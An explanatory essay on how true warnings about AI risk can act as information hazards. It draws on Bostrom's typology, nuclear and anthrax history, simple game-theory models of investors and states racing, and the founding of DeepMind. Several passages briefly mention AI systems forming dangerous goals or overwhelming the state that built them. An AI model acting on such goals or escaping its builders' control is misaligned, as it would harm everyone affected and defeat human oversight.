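# Information hazards in explaining AI risk to investors, policymakers and the public

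## What is an information hazard, and how can a true warning be one?

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) and described more than thirty types, with examples ranging from the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb to a football result that spoils the match for someone planning to watch it later. A true warning about artificial intelligence (AI) can be an information hazard because showing that advanced AI is dangerous usually requires showing that it is powerful, which gives people a reason to pay for it.

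Suppose a researcher tells a wealthy investor that AI systems may come to match people across most intellectual work, a level of ability called artificial general intelligence (AGI). She adds that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably do what its makers intend, and that a failure could be catastrophic. The investor believes her. A month later he puts money into a company that plans to build AGI, because he thinks someone will build it anyway and he would rather it were people he trusts. Everything she told him may have been true, and she never recommended the investment.

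The investor is part of the outside audience for AI research, meaning the investors, officials, legislators, journalists and members of the public who do not do such research themselves. His money is capability funding, which is private or public money that pays for making AI systems more powerful rather than safer. It causes acceleration if some level of AI capability arrives earlier than it otherwise would have. It may not have that effect, because the company might have raised the same sum elsewhere within the week. In that case, the researcher's talk would have changed little except who owns shares in the company.

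### Why the definition covers only true information

Bostrom leaves false information aside because many of the ways it does harm are obvious. For AI, another reason to treat it separately is that accuracy can correct the harm from false information but not from true information. A founder who overstates what his product can do may attract capability funding, as the researcher did, but investors lose interest once they learn what the product really does. The researcher's listener invested because he understood her correctly, so a clearer explanation might only have made him invest sooner.

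In practice, it is hard to tell whether a researcher's warning about AGI is an information hazard or a mistake, because claims about AGI are mostly forecasts that neither speaker nor listener can check at the time. The effect on the investor's money is the same either way. It helps a little that Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk of harm, not as harm itself. The research group Convergence Analysis therefore concludes, in *What are information hazards*, that writing a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. When nobody can name a specific way that true information might do harm, the group prefers to call it a "potential" information hazard, so that the term does not end up covering all of biology. Warnings about AI seem specific enough to count without that qualifier, because the listener may conclude that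 AI is worth building and then fund it or build it.

### Six ways for information to travel

Bostrom sorts information hazards by how the information travels, which he divides into six modes, and by what harm it does. The AI examples that follow are not his.

A *data hazard* is a risk from spreading specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The closest equivalent in AI is the model weights of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI systems of its time. Weights are the numbers in a model that training produces, and a thief who has them and enough computers can run the model.

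An *idea hazard* needs no such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes just demonstrating that something is possible makes others more likely to copy it. In AI, the statement that larger models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable might count, because somebody with money and good engineers can work out the rest without being given any code.

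An idea can pose an *attention hazard* even if it is already in print. Bostrom points out that there are countless ways to do harm and that an adversary has to search through them, so drawing his attention to the potent ones shortens the search. The same can happen with people who mean no harm. An investor has a vast number of possible uses for a fortune, and a respected scientist who tells him that one technology could change everything shortens his search considerably.

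The researcher in the example shared no weights or code, so her talk was not a data hazard. It was an idea hazard if the investor had never considered that AGI might be possible, and an attention hazard if he had read about AGI but not taken it seriously. The distinction matters because people who favour speaking openly about AI often reply that everything they say is already public. That is a fair answer to concerns about idea hazards, but it doesn't address attention hazards. Bostrom calls it a mistake to suppose that discussing a public idea further can do no more harm.

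The remaining three modes are easier to overlook. A *template hazard* arises when people imitate an example, often without anyone having put it into words. If one company shows that a founder can attract money and talent by promising to build a dangerous technology carefully, other founders can copy the arrangement without learning any technical secrets. A *signaling hazard* lies in what a message reveals about its sender. A developer that declares its new model too dangerous to release tells its competitors that it has something worth having. This hazard can also keep people silent. In Bostrom's own example, serious academics avoid subjects that attract crackpots for fear of looking like crackpots too, and important work goes undone. A scientist who keeps quiet about AGI to protect his reputation would be a case of this.

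Finally, an *evocation hazard* comes from how information is presented. A vivid description can trigger states of mind that a dry one would not. For example, a speaker could list a future system's capabilities in a table or describe a machine that outthinks every general and scientist alive. Even if the content is the same, the vivid description is more likely to make an ambitious official want the machine.

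### Enemies, competitors and the technology itself

Two of the harms in Bostrom's list bear directly on warnings about AI. An *enemy hazard* exists when information strengthens someone who may intend harm. A warning that AI could decide wars creates one if a hostile government responds by starting a military programme. A *competitiveness hazard* exists when information strengthens a rival, even one with no ill will. Bostrom's example is the rival job applicant who knew more and got the job. When the investor funds a second AGI company, the first company's position weakens, and this affects everyone if the first company then cuts short its safety testing to stay ahead.

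Bostrom uses a separate category, *development hazard*, for progress that would be dangerous no matter who was competing, for instance because the technology is likely to cause a severe accident. He counts AI that surpasses human intelligence among the most serious possible examples. The category an observer chooses depends largely on what they fear. Someone who thinks AGI would be safe in the right hands will worry mainly about enemies and competitors, and may even welcome the investor's decision, while someone who thinks nobody can yet build it safely will see any acceleration as a loss.

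Bostrom uses a military example to show how the categories interact. Suppose that weapons come in generations, and that a leading country can never keep more than about one generation secret from its enemy. If the leader introduces new generations faster, its secrets leak faster too, so its lead stays the same size and both countries sooner reach a level at which war is more destructive. If some weapon is also close to the best possible of its kind (Bostrom suggests the hydrogen bomb), everyone eventually reaches the same level and the leader loses its advantage. A leader in this position might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The argument assumes that secrets leak this way, which Bostrom offers as a possibility and does not try to establish.

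### Two other things that people call infohazards

People who work on AI safety often shorten the term to "infohazard" and use it for two things that have little to do with acceleration. One is instructions for misuse, such as the steps for making a pathogen more contagious or for breaking into a power company's computers. The other is an idea that harms the person who learns it. Bloom and Alex_Altair's *Information Hazards*, an entry in an online reference work for the field, gives an example of each: a formula for easy cold fusion in a garage and an idea that causes great mental harm. Convergence Analysis suggests calling ideas that hurt the knower "knowledge hazards", and complains that some people use "information hazard" to mean only those.

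These call for different responses. A speaker can usually warn about misuse without including the dangerous instructions. For example, an official can learn that AI might help someone make a biological weapon without learning how. This is harder with acceleration, because the harmful claim, that AI is or will soon be extremely powerful, is most of the warning. The harm from acceleration also doesn't fall on the listener in particular, and an investor may well get rich from it.

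Bostrom set out to catalogue the ways true information can do harm, and did not try to measure how common or serious they are. He does not conclude that people should keep quiet. In many cases, he writes, the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, since the benefits of information may far outweigh the harms and ignorance has its own dangers.

### Fission: two warnings and a bomb

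Nobody yet knows how the development of AI will turn out, but historians know how the development of nuclear weapons did. Early in that history, people acted on several warnings. It would be useful to know the counterfactual effect of each warning, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, but the historical record seldom shows this directly.

The best-known warning is Albert Einstein's. Physicists announced the discovery of uranium fission in January 1939, and a small group of foreign-born scientists in the United States, centred on Leo Szilard, soon tried to interest the government in fission's military uses. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of the American atomic bomb project, reports that George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department in March 1939 and arranged a conference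 with the physicist Enrico Fermi. The Navy expressed interest and asked to be kept informed, but did nothing more.

In July Szilard and his colleague Eugene Wigner went to see Einstein, which led to the *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939). In the letter, dated 2 August, Einstein raised the prospect of "a new type of bomb". He believed that the German government was supporting uranium research, and he urged the American government to do the same. According to the US Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, the economist Alexander Sachs raised the matter with Franklin Roosevelt on 11 October. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about where to find the money, but he was convinced over breakfast the next morning. By the department's account, he concluded that the United States could not risk letting Hitler alone have such bombs.

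The sums that followed were tiny. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which first met on 21 October and recommended on 1 November buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements. Smyth traces the first transfer of funds, $6,000 from the Army and Navy, to a memorandum of 20 February 1940. When a proper research contract began that November, for $40,000, the scientists had spent only about $3,200 of the original $6,000, on graphite and cadmium. A year later the government had approved sixteen uranium projects at a total of about $300,000. By then the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which worked on radar, had a budget of several million dollars.

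So the letter led to a committee and very little money, and the Department of Energy describes Roosevelt's approval as only the first of many decisions that led to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The letter is also an imperfect parallel to the researcher and her investor, because Einstein asked for a programme and got one, so nothing had backfired from his point of view. But it is an example of a head of government moving from "this could be terrible" to "we had better have it" in roughly a day. It is unclear from the record whether the bomb would have come later without the letter.

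There is a better case that the second warning, which came from Britain, changed the pace of events. In July 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime scientific research, received a draft report by a British committee code-named MAUD. Only days earlier, he had found a report by American scientists disappointing. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the committee's main conclusions were that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. The department says the British report helped the American effort "turn the corner", partly because its authors were highly regarded in Washington.

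James Conant, a close colleague of Bush, shows the change of mind most clearly. He had argued for shelving the uranium project until the war was over. In September 1941, after physicists had laid out the plans for a weapon, he told them, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Moving Forward*, 2014). On 9 October, Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt without waiting for the American committee that was checking them, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Roosevelt agreed to broaden the programme and fund it from a special source.

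The British report should not get all the credit. Smyth describes other pressures in the same months: new measurements on uranium-235 had come in, several physicists were urging Bush to act, and the government had already approved a further $267,000 on 18 July based on an earlier American review. The American reviewing committee never saw the British report and independently reached a similar, if more cautious, verdict in November. This suggests the United States might have made the same decision anyway, perhaps some months later. The British also sent more than a warning. Their report contained plans and numbers, which makes it partly a data hazard in Bostrom's terms, though "hazard" is an odd word for information shared between allies. Its effect therefore cannot show that a general claim about the power of a technology would have had the same result.

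### Anthrax: a warning that an enemy heard

A warning can draw an enemy's attention to a weapon, as a message from al-Qaeda shows. On 15 April 1999, Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atif, about a book he had been reading on biological and chemical weapons. Despite the extreme danger of these weapons, he wrote, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done so, he explained, by warning again and again that people could easily make such weapons from common materials. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces the message, which a journalist found on a computer he bought in Kabul.

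The centre thinks he may have had William Cohen in mind, then the US Secretary of Defense. In November 1997, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. His demonstration is a clear example of an attention hazard. In a newspaper article, the biological weapons scholar Milton Leitenberg (2006) went further, calling exaggeration of the threat "almost certainly the single major factor" in terrorist interest in such weapons.

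That is probably too strong. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's weapons work to a longstanding ambition and points out that its leaders regarded getting such weapons as an obligation years before 2001. The Combating Terrorism Center itself notes that the structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s already included a committee on weapons of mass destruction, and that bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998, the year before the memo. Al-Zawahiri's remark is good evidence of what he believed had drawn his attention to these particular weapons, but weak evidence that al-Qaeda would otherwise not have pursued mass killing. On a modest reading, the warnings directed an existing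 ambition toward these weapons, which is enough to make them an attention hazard.

Discussions of the memo tend to overlook that the claim that impressed al-Zawahiri was largely false. His programme started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the microbiologist he recruited could obtain neither a strain of anthrax that causes disease nor the vaccine against it. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A successor kept working in Kandahar until the American-led intervention of October 2001 forced the group to abandon the laboratory. Bostrom's definition, read strictly, therefore covers only part of this case. The warning was true in that anthrax can kill a great many people, but the claim that anyone could easily make a weapon of it was hype, and it drew the group into a project at which it failed.

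### When silence gives the secret away

Saying less can also be risky. Bostrom cautions that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because an adversary who notices may infer that the subject is valuable and put more effort into it. His example is *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's memoir, which Bostrom considers rather dull. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

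Physicists faced a more serious version of this problem in 1939. That spring, Szilard's group tried to get physicists to agree voluntarily to stop publishing further fission research. According to Smyth, leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, apparently because one American letter had gone to a journal before everyone had joined. Publication continued fairly freely for another year. In the spring of 1940, Gregory Breit proposed a committee to review sensitive papers. Journal editors sent it any papers they had doubts about, the members judged whether each should appear, and the scientists complied though no law required it. Smyth calls the arrangement very successful in preventing publication.

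The effort to keep nuclear research out of journals may have succeeded too visibly. In 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had co-discovered the spontaneous fission of uranium, was serving in the Red Army when he came across some recent foreign journals. According to *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical piece on the popular-science site Scientific Russia, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union resume its own research and build one.

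How much this letter mattered is uncertain. By the same account, the authorities recalled Flerov from the front only in 1943, when intelligence had confirmed the Western work. The Department of Energy instead says that internal British discussions of the MAUD report probably first alerted Soviet intelligence to that work. If so, spies would have brought the news to Stalin even if no one had noticed the missing papers.

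The physicists may still have been right to withhold their results. Flerov inferred from the gap that a bomb programme probably existed, but the papers themselves would also have given him measurements, which would have been more useful to anybody building a reactor or a bomb. In Bostrom's terms, the scientists prevented a data hazard but created an idea hazard. The idea was easy to infer because the change was abrupt. Physicists had published freely on fission and then, within a year or so, stopped, so a specialist who knew what the journals should have contained could notice what was missing. If a frontier developer had published its methods for years and suddenly stopped writing about one of them, its competitors could notice in the same way.

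## How does a warning about AI turn into money for building it?

People who warn about AI usually claim that it will become very powerful and that building it in a hurry is dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, thinks that listeners often take in only the claim about power, because it is easier to understand. Those listeners then have a reason to build AI quickly, or to pay somebody else to.

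In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a January 2023 post on his website, Karnofsky describes a speaker who wants a friend to care more about the risks of AI. The friend won't worry about a technology he thinks is weak, so the speaker first argues that AI could become tremendously powerful within their lifetimes. The friend is convinced, but before he has followed the harder argument about the dangers of haste, he announces that people or countries he likes must build it first and "runs off to help build powerful AI as fast as possible".

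The friend in this story has drawn a reasonable conclusion from the part of the warning he understood. Karnofsky doubts that opening with the danger is much safer, because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important". Someone who hears only that AI might destroy the world also learns that it might be powerful enough to do so.

### Competition and caution

Karnofsky describes the friend's mistake as a choice between two ways of looking at AI. In the competition frame, who builds powerful AI first matters most. In the caution frame, racing to build it could make everyone worse off, either because AI systems form dangerous goals or because people fight over the power those systems bring.

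A warning about AI can raise or lower funding for AI capabilities, depending on whether a wealthy listener thinks in terms of competition or caution. Someone focused on competition may push for more AI investment in the less authoritarian countries, or help a company with wise leaders move faster, while someone focused on caution may try to stop governments and investors from "shoveling money into AI research".

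Karnofsky explains in an earlier post, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, why he expects competition to win by default. People find it more stirring to help the good side beat the bad side than to help everyone avoid a disaster that nobody intended. They also tend to be too sure which side is the good one. (According to an essay in Time, the "we" who must sprint ahead usually means researchers in the West, or even those at one particular company.) Speeding up a favourite company or country is exciting and often lucrative, while caution is much less so. Finally, it is easier to fear falling behind a frightening rival than to fear an AI system with the wrong goals, which sounds like science fiction.

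He puts serious weight on both frames, including competition, and says he is unsure which matters more. He also notes that a cautious person might want one country to hurry now so that it has a long enough lead to slow down later. This makes the story harder to test, because when somebody hears a warning and then funds a frontier developer, an observer can't tell from the money alone whether the funder missed the argument about haste or weighed it and disagreed.

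Karnofsky worries most about people in and around government, especially in national security. He sees their culture as preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and comparatively uninterested in dangers that threaten their own country only by threatening the whole world. He imagines their typical response as "If AI is dangerous, we've gotta build it first", which is very close to what Conant told the physicists about the atomic bomb in 1941.

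Karnofsky writes that he has seen something like his story in "multiple significant instances", but adds that he shouldn't give specific examples. Someone who runs a large foundation may well have watched such cases up close, but readers cannot check who the people were, what they had believed beforehand or whether they would have built AI anyway. The mechanism he describes is plausible, but the evidence for it here is one informed person's account.

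There is some indirect evidence that fear of AI and support for using it can go together. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. People who saw greater risks in AI generally, such as mass unemployment or a threat to humanity's existence, were slightly more supportive of these uses. After allowing for other attitudes, each extra point on the seven-point risk scale went with 0.10 points more support. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The effect was less than a quarter the size of the one for perceived benefits, but it was if anything stronger for the system that kills without human intervention.

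One explanation that Jungherr and colleagues offer is close to Karnofsky's. People may worry about AI because they think it is powerful, expect other states to be developing it for war, and conclude that their own military needs it. Another is that people who give AI a high risk score simply think that AI matters. The survey was conducted only once, so it can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't show that a warning would change anyone's mind. The respondents were also members of the public, who do not control defence budgets.

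### An investor who understands everything

In Karnofsky's story, the trouble comes from a half-understood message. A simple calculation suggests that an investor could understand all of it and still put money in. The numbers in this example and the next two are invented.

Suppose a company needs $2bn for a project that will return $100bn if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An investor thinks the chance of success is 1%, so he expects a return of $1bn on average and doesn't invest. Then he hears a talk about how powerful AI is likely to become and raises his estimate to 10%. The speaker also persuades him that one success in ten would end in a global catastrophe in which he would lose his gains.

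| What the investor believes | Expected return | Expected profit after paying $2bn |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of success | $1bn | –$1bn |
| 10% chance of success | $10bn | $8bn |
| 10% chance of success, but one success in ten ends in catastrophe | $9bn | $7bn |

The claim about power raises the investor's expected return by $9bn, while the claim about danger lowers it by only $1bn. The speaker didn't need to be very persuasive, because even allowing for the catastrophe, the project becomes a good bet once the investor puts the chance of success above about 2.2%.

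The investor's beliefs also imply a 1% chance (10% of 10%) that the project causes a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, roughly a year of global economic output, the expected harm is $1 trillion, more than a hundred times his expected profit. But if that harm fell evenly on eight billion people, his own share would be about $125. Economists call the rest an externality, because it falls on people who have no part in the deal.

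This calculation assumes that the investor cares only about money, doesn't mind risk, and will never have to compensate anyone. It also assumes he could put a price on the catastrophe. With the numbers above, he would have to value everything he stands to lose at more than $700bn before the investment stopped being worthwhile. But he might refuse at any price if the catastrophe would kill him and his family, and some people would refuse a 1% chance of ending the world on moral grounds alone.

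Still, even an investor who values his life that highly might fund the project if he believes somebody else will do so if he doesn't. Refusing would then mean giving up the profit without being any safer from the catastrophe. This belief probably does more than greed to turn a well-understood warning into an investment, and it can become self-fulfilling if enough investors hold it.

### Two states that would both rather wait

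A government has more reason than an investor to care about a catastrophe, since it and its citizens would lose everything. It may still build AI to get ahead of a rival or avoid falling behind one.

Suppose two equally matched states can each either build AGI or hold back. Getting AGI first is worth 10 to a state, and the rival getting it first is worth –10. Both believe there is a 10% chance that nobody will be able to control the AI, which would be worth –50 to each state no matter who built it. If neither builds, both score 0. If only one builds, it scores 10 with 90% probability and –50 with 10% probability, for an average of 4, while the other state averages –14. If both build, each is equally likely to be first, so the gains and losses from the race cancel out, and the risk of catastrophe leaves each with an average of –5. Each cell in the table gives State A's average score, followed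 by State B's.

| | State B holds back | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 0, 0 | –14, 4 |
| **State A builds** | 4, –14 | –5, –5 |

State A does better by building whether B holds back (4 rather than 0) or builds (–5 rather than –14). The same is true for B. So both build and score –5, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If neither government had thought AGI possible until a scientist warned them about it, her warning moved them from 0 to –5, even though each responded to it sensibly.

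The result depends heavily on how likely the states think catastrophe is. If they put the chance of losing control at 20%, a state that builds alone averages –2 and would do better to hold back as long as its rival does too. Building alone becomes the worse choice when the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by how bad it would be, exceeds the chance of success multiplied by the value of winning. With these numbers, that happens once the chance of catastrophe passes one in six, or about 17%. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives the general rule. The risk the states believe they face must exceed 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

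Above that threshold, the states are in a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, where each wants to do whatever the other does. This is a better position, but holding back is still risky. At a 20% risk, a state averages –10 if both build and –18 if it holds back while its rival builds. It should therefore hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will do the same. At a 50% risk, it needs to be only 20% sure. A warning that makes the danger vivid can therefore reduce how much the states need to trust each other to hold back, but they will still need some trust unless they think catastrophe is certain.

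A government's estimate of its rival matters just as much. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example in which the United States is close to developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The United States believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of the system if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, since China would either lose control too or gain a decisive military advantage. Because holding back carries the greater risk, a state concerned above all with its own survival will build.

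In this example, a warning's effect depends on which of the two figures it changes. If it persuades American officials that the chance of losing control is 25%, they should hold back. If it persuades them only that China now takes superintelligence seriously, they have a stronger reason to build. A public warning could easily change both figures, because the officials know that people in Beijing can hear it too.

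More elaborate models of a race lead to similar conclusions. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) argue in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that states tend to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the risks they perceive, and that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs are higher. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a pause would be in each state's own interest if the perceived cost of losing control were high enough. Two of that paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the work has not been peer reviewed. But the emphasis on perception seems right, and it makes warnings important here, because a government acts on the danger it believes in and gets much of that belief from people who warn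 it.

### One listener in fifty

Speakers often address many people at once, which raises the chance that at least one listener will react by building AI or funding it. If 50 people hear a talk and each independently has a 2% chance of reacting this way, the chance that nobody does is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance that at least one person does is therefore about 64%.

On average, one of the 50 listeners to such a talk would start building AI, and any caution among the other 49 would not cancel out his investment. He can found a company without asking them, and they could stop him only if they agreed to act together and had some authority over him. The speaker could still reasonably think the talk had gone well, since most listeners would not start building anything and some might become more cautious.

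The 64% chance applies only if the listeners decide independently. If all 50 work for one firm and do whatever its chief executive decides, the chance that anybody reacts falls to 2%, but if one does, all 50 do. The average number of builders is one in both cases. Real audiences lie between these extremes, and enthusiasm may also spread from one listener to another after the talk.

Better wording can lower each listener's chance of reacting badly, but a larger audience can undo the gain. If the speaker cuts that chance to 0.2%, the risk that at least one person in a room of 50 reacts badly falls to about 10%. If a recording of the talk reaches 500 similar people, the risk goes back up to about 63%. Similar arithmetic applies when any one of many speakers can publish alone, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

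These figures also measure only the chance that somebody reacts, not the chance that AI arrives sooner. The listener may join a company that would otherwise have hired someone equally good, or start one that fails.

### Where the chain breaks

All three calculations assume that the warning told the listener something new about AI's power. If the investor already thought the project had a 10% chance of success, the talk could only have lowered his expected return, from $10bn to $9bn. Likewise, a government that already has a large AI programme may learn only about the danger. This limits the mechanism, but a warning can still be an attention hazard, and a respected speaker may raise an investor's estimate of the chance of success from 1% to 10%.

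Katzke and Futerman point out that if a rival state has not yet grasped what superintelligence could do, there is nobody to race against, and the usual argument for a national project no longer holds. A government that announces such a project to stay ahead may alert its rival by doing so.

Many listeners lack the means to build anything. If only five of the 50 people in the room have the money, skill or authority to act, the chance that at least one of them starts building drops from 64% to about 10%. But people who warn about AI have good reason to seek out the people who can act. An investor who could fund a frontier developer could also fund safety research, and an official who could start a military programme could also draft a law. Talking to people who can't act is safer but less useful, and they may still repeat what they heard to someone with more money.

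The prospect of sharing the harm would deter the investor more easily than it would deter the two states. If the law made him insure the world against the catastrophe, a fair premium would be about $1 trillion, and he would drop the project. The states already take full account of their own destruction, and at a 10% risk each still does better by building, whatever the other does. Either state would gain by breaking a promise not to build, so the promise would need a penalty to enforce it.

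Finally, the listener may understand that whoever builds the system might be unable to control it. The competition frame assumes that the winner can use the system it builds. Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing undermines this assumption, because an AI system that could overwhelm every rival military could also overwhelm the state that built it. A lead that large would also probably require very sudden progress, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. If they are right, a listener should worry more about losing control the more powerful he expects AI to be.

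Katja Grace has long argued that AI is not clearly an arms race, by which she means that going fast may not be good for a developer even from a selfish point of view. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) she calls this "a hard point to get across", since the developers say that they are racing and visibly are. Experts can't settle the matter for the listener either. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who work on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that such failures would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others above 95%. An investor who hopes that his own company will avoid them can therefore find a specialist who agrees with him.

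A listener who accepts the danger may also hear, in the same talk, that the prize is larger than he thought. Suppose the two states come to value winning at 40 instead of 10, and still value catastrophe at –50. Even a state that was certain its rival would hold back would then build at any risk below 44%, up from 17%. If the warning also raised the states' estimate of the risk from 10% to 30%, they would still build.

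## Did warnings about AI help to found the companies that build it?

Warnings about AI helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic, and they brought at least one early investor to DeepMind. All three companies are now leading frontier developers. DeepMind's first backer seems to have been drawn more by AI's promise than by its danger. It is much harder to say whether the warnings made AI arrive sooner, because by 2012 large companies were already bidding for the same researchers for commercial reasons.

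Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known statement that the warnings backfired. He wrote in a post on 3 February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Yudkowsky is a self-taught AI researcher who, according to a profile in TIME, has spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI could kill all of humanity. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone respectable took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also reports the last remark.

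Altman knows why he started OpenAI, so his word on that deserves more weight than his ranking. The ranking puts Yudkowsky ahead of the scientists who made the technology work, and Altman was answering a critic who had been accusing companies like his of endangering everybody. The post also lumps together several kinds of influence. Someone can interest people in AGI, or introduce a founder to an investor, without warning anyone about AI.

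### DeepMind's first money

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, was a software engineer in 2000 when a talk by Yudkowsky turned his attention to superintelligence. Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to arrive sooner at the time, and only later came to think that it would probably be a disaster, so the talk that influenced Legg was not a warning.

Legg gives some of the credit to a book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He told TIME that he first estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 after reading it. He took the forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in 2003, and called his thesis "Machine Super Intelligence". In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, at University College London. The next year, they and Hassabis's friend Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind to build AGI.

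Legg and Hassabis needed money, and in August 2010 Legg took Hassabis to San Francisco for the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. Hassabis gave a talk on approaches to building AGI. According to JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, he hesitated before saying "AGI", as though he had just realised he was stating his ambition out loud. According to millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells the story from a recent biography of Hassabis, Legg introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to the investor Peter Thiel.

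Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and had decided to talk about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, places the encounter at a party in Thiel's town house. But Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the biography, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis caught Thiel's interest at the conference with a remark about the balance between the bishop and the knight, and made his real pitch at the house the next day. Thiel and his firm agreed to invest £1.4m, or about $2.25m.

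Neither account suggests that Thiel paid because he was afraid of AI. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the biography, reports that he was comfortable with DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet. He has since become openly hostile to people who want to slow AI down. In lectures in September 2025, according to Gizmodo, he described the modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", although he had once funded Eliezer Yudkowsky. These later opinions are poor evidence of his motive in 2010, but they give little reason to think he acted out of fear.

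So the promise of AGI probably persuaded Thiel, but Yudkowsky's introduction may still have mattered a great deal. In 2010 very few people thought AGI worth discussing, and those who feared it and those who wanted to build it went to the same conference. That made the conference one of the best places for a founder to find an investor open to the idea. Speakers who gather an audience to discuss a dangerous technology can therefore help the people who want to build it, even if nobody in the audience misunderstands them.

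### Lunch at SpaceX

Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind is a clearer case of a warning that attracted money. He and Hassabis met about two years after the Thiel deal, at a conference organised by Thiel's fund, and later had lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said he planned to colonise Mars so that people could escape the dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow them and destroy humanity there too. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk was speechless because he had not considered that danger. He soon invested to be closer to the technology.

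This was an idea hazard, since a single remark made a very rich man want a share in the thing it described.

Mallaby gives a different ending to the same lunch, in which Musk fell silent for a long time, said he wanted to do AI too, and tried to buy the company. Mallaby attributes this to Musk's wish to be the dominant industrialist of the century. Hassabis turned him down because Musk had no serious computing power at the time. Fear and ambition may both have motivated Musk, and he may not have known which was stronger. In either case, he would have learned from the remark that AI may matter more than rockets.

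It also matters who gave the warning. Hassabis ran a start-up that needed capital, and he was talking to a billionaire whose attention he had sought. The lunch therefore shows that danger can help sell a technology, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when someone who wants to slow AI down explains why.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who later became one of the main funders of work on AI risk, is a better example of an investor who worried about AI. His investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, a stake that would have been worth about $6.5m at the price Google later paid. Tallinn did not take part in the first round, and he has corrected people who sometimes name him with Thiel as one of the original backers. His money may have helped DeepMind grow, but it can't explain how the company got started.

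### "Someone other than Google"

Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for about $650m. Musk profited from the sale but was unhappy to lose what influence he had over the company. He also disagreed with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, about whether AI would be a threat, and the two argued late into the evening at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page looked forward to a future in which many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. Musk said that AI would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans.

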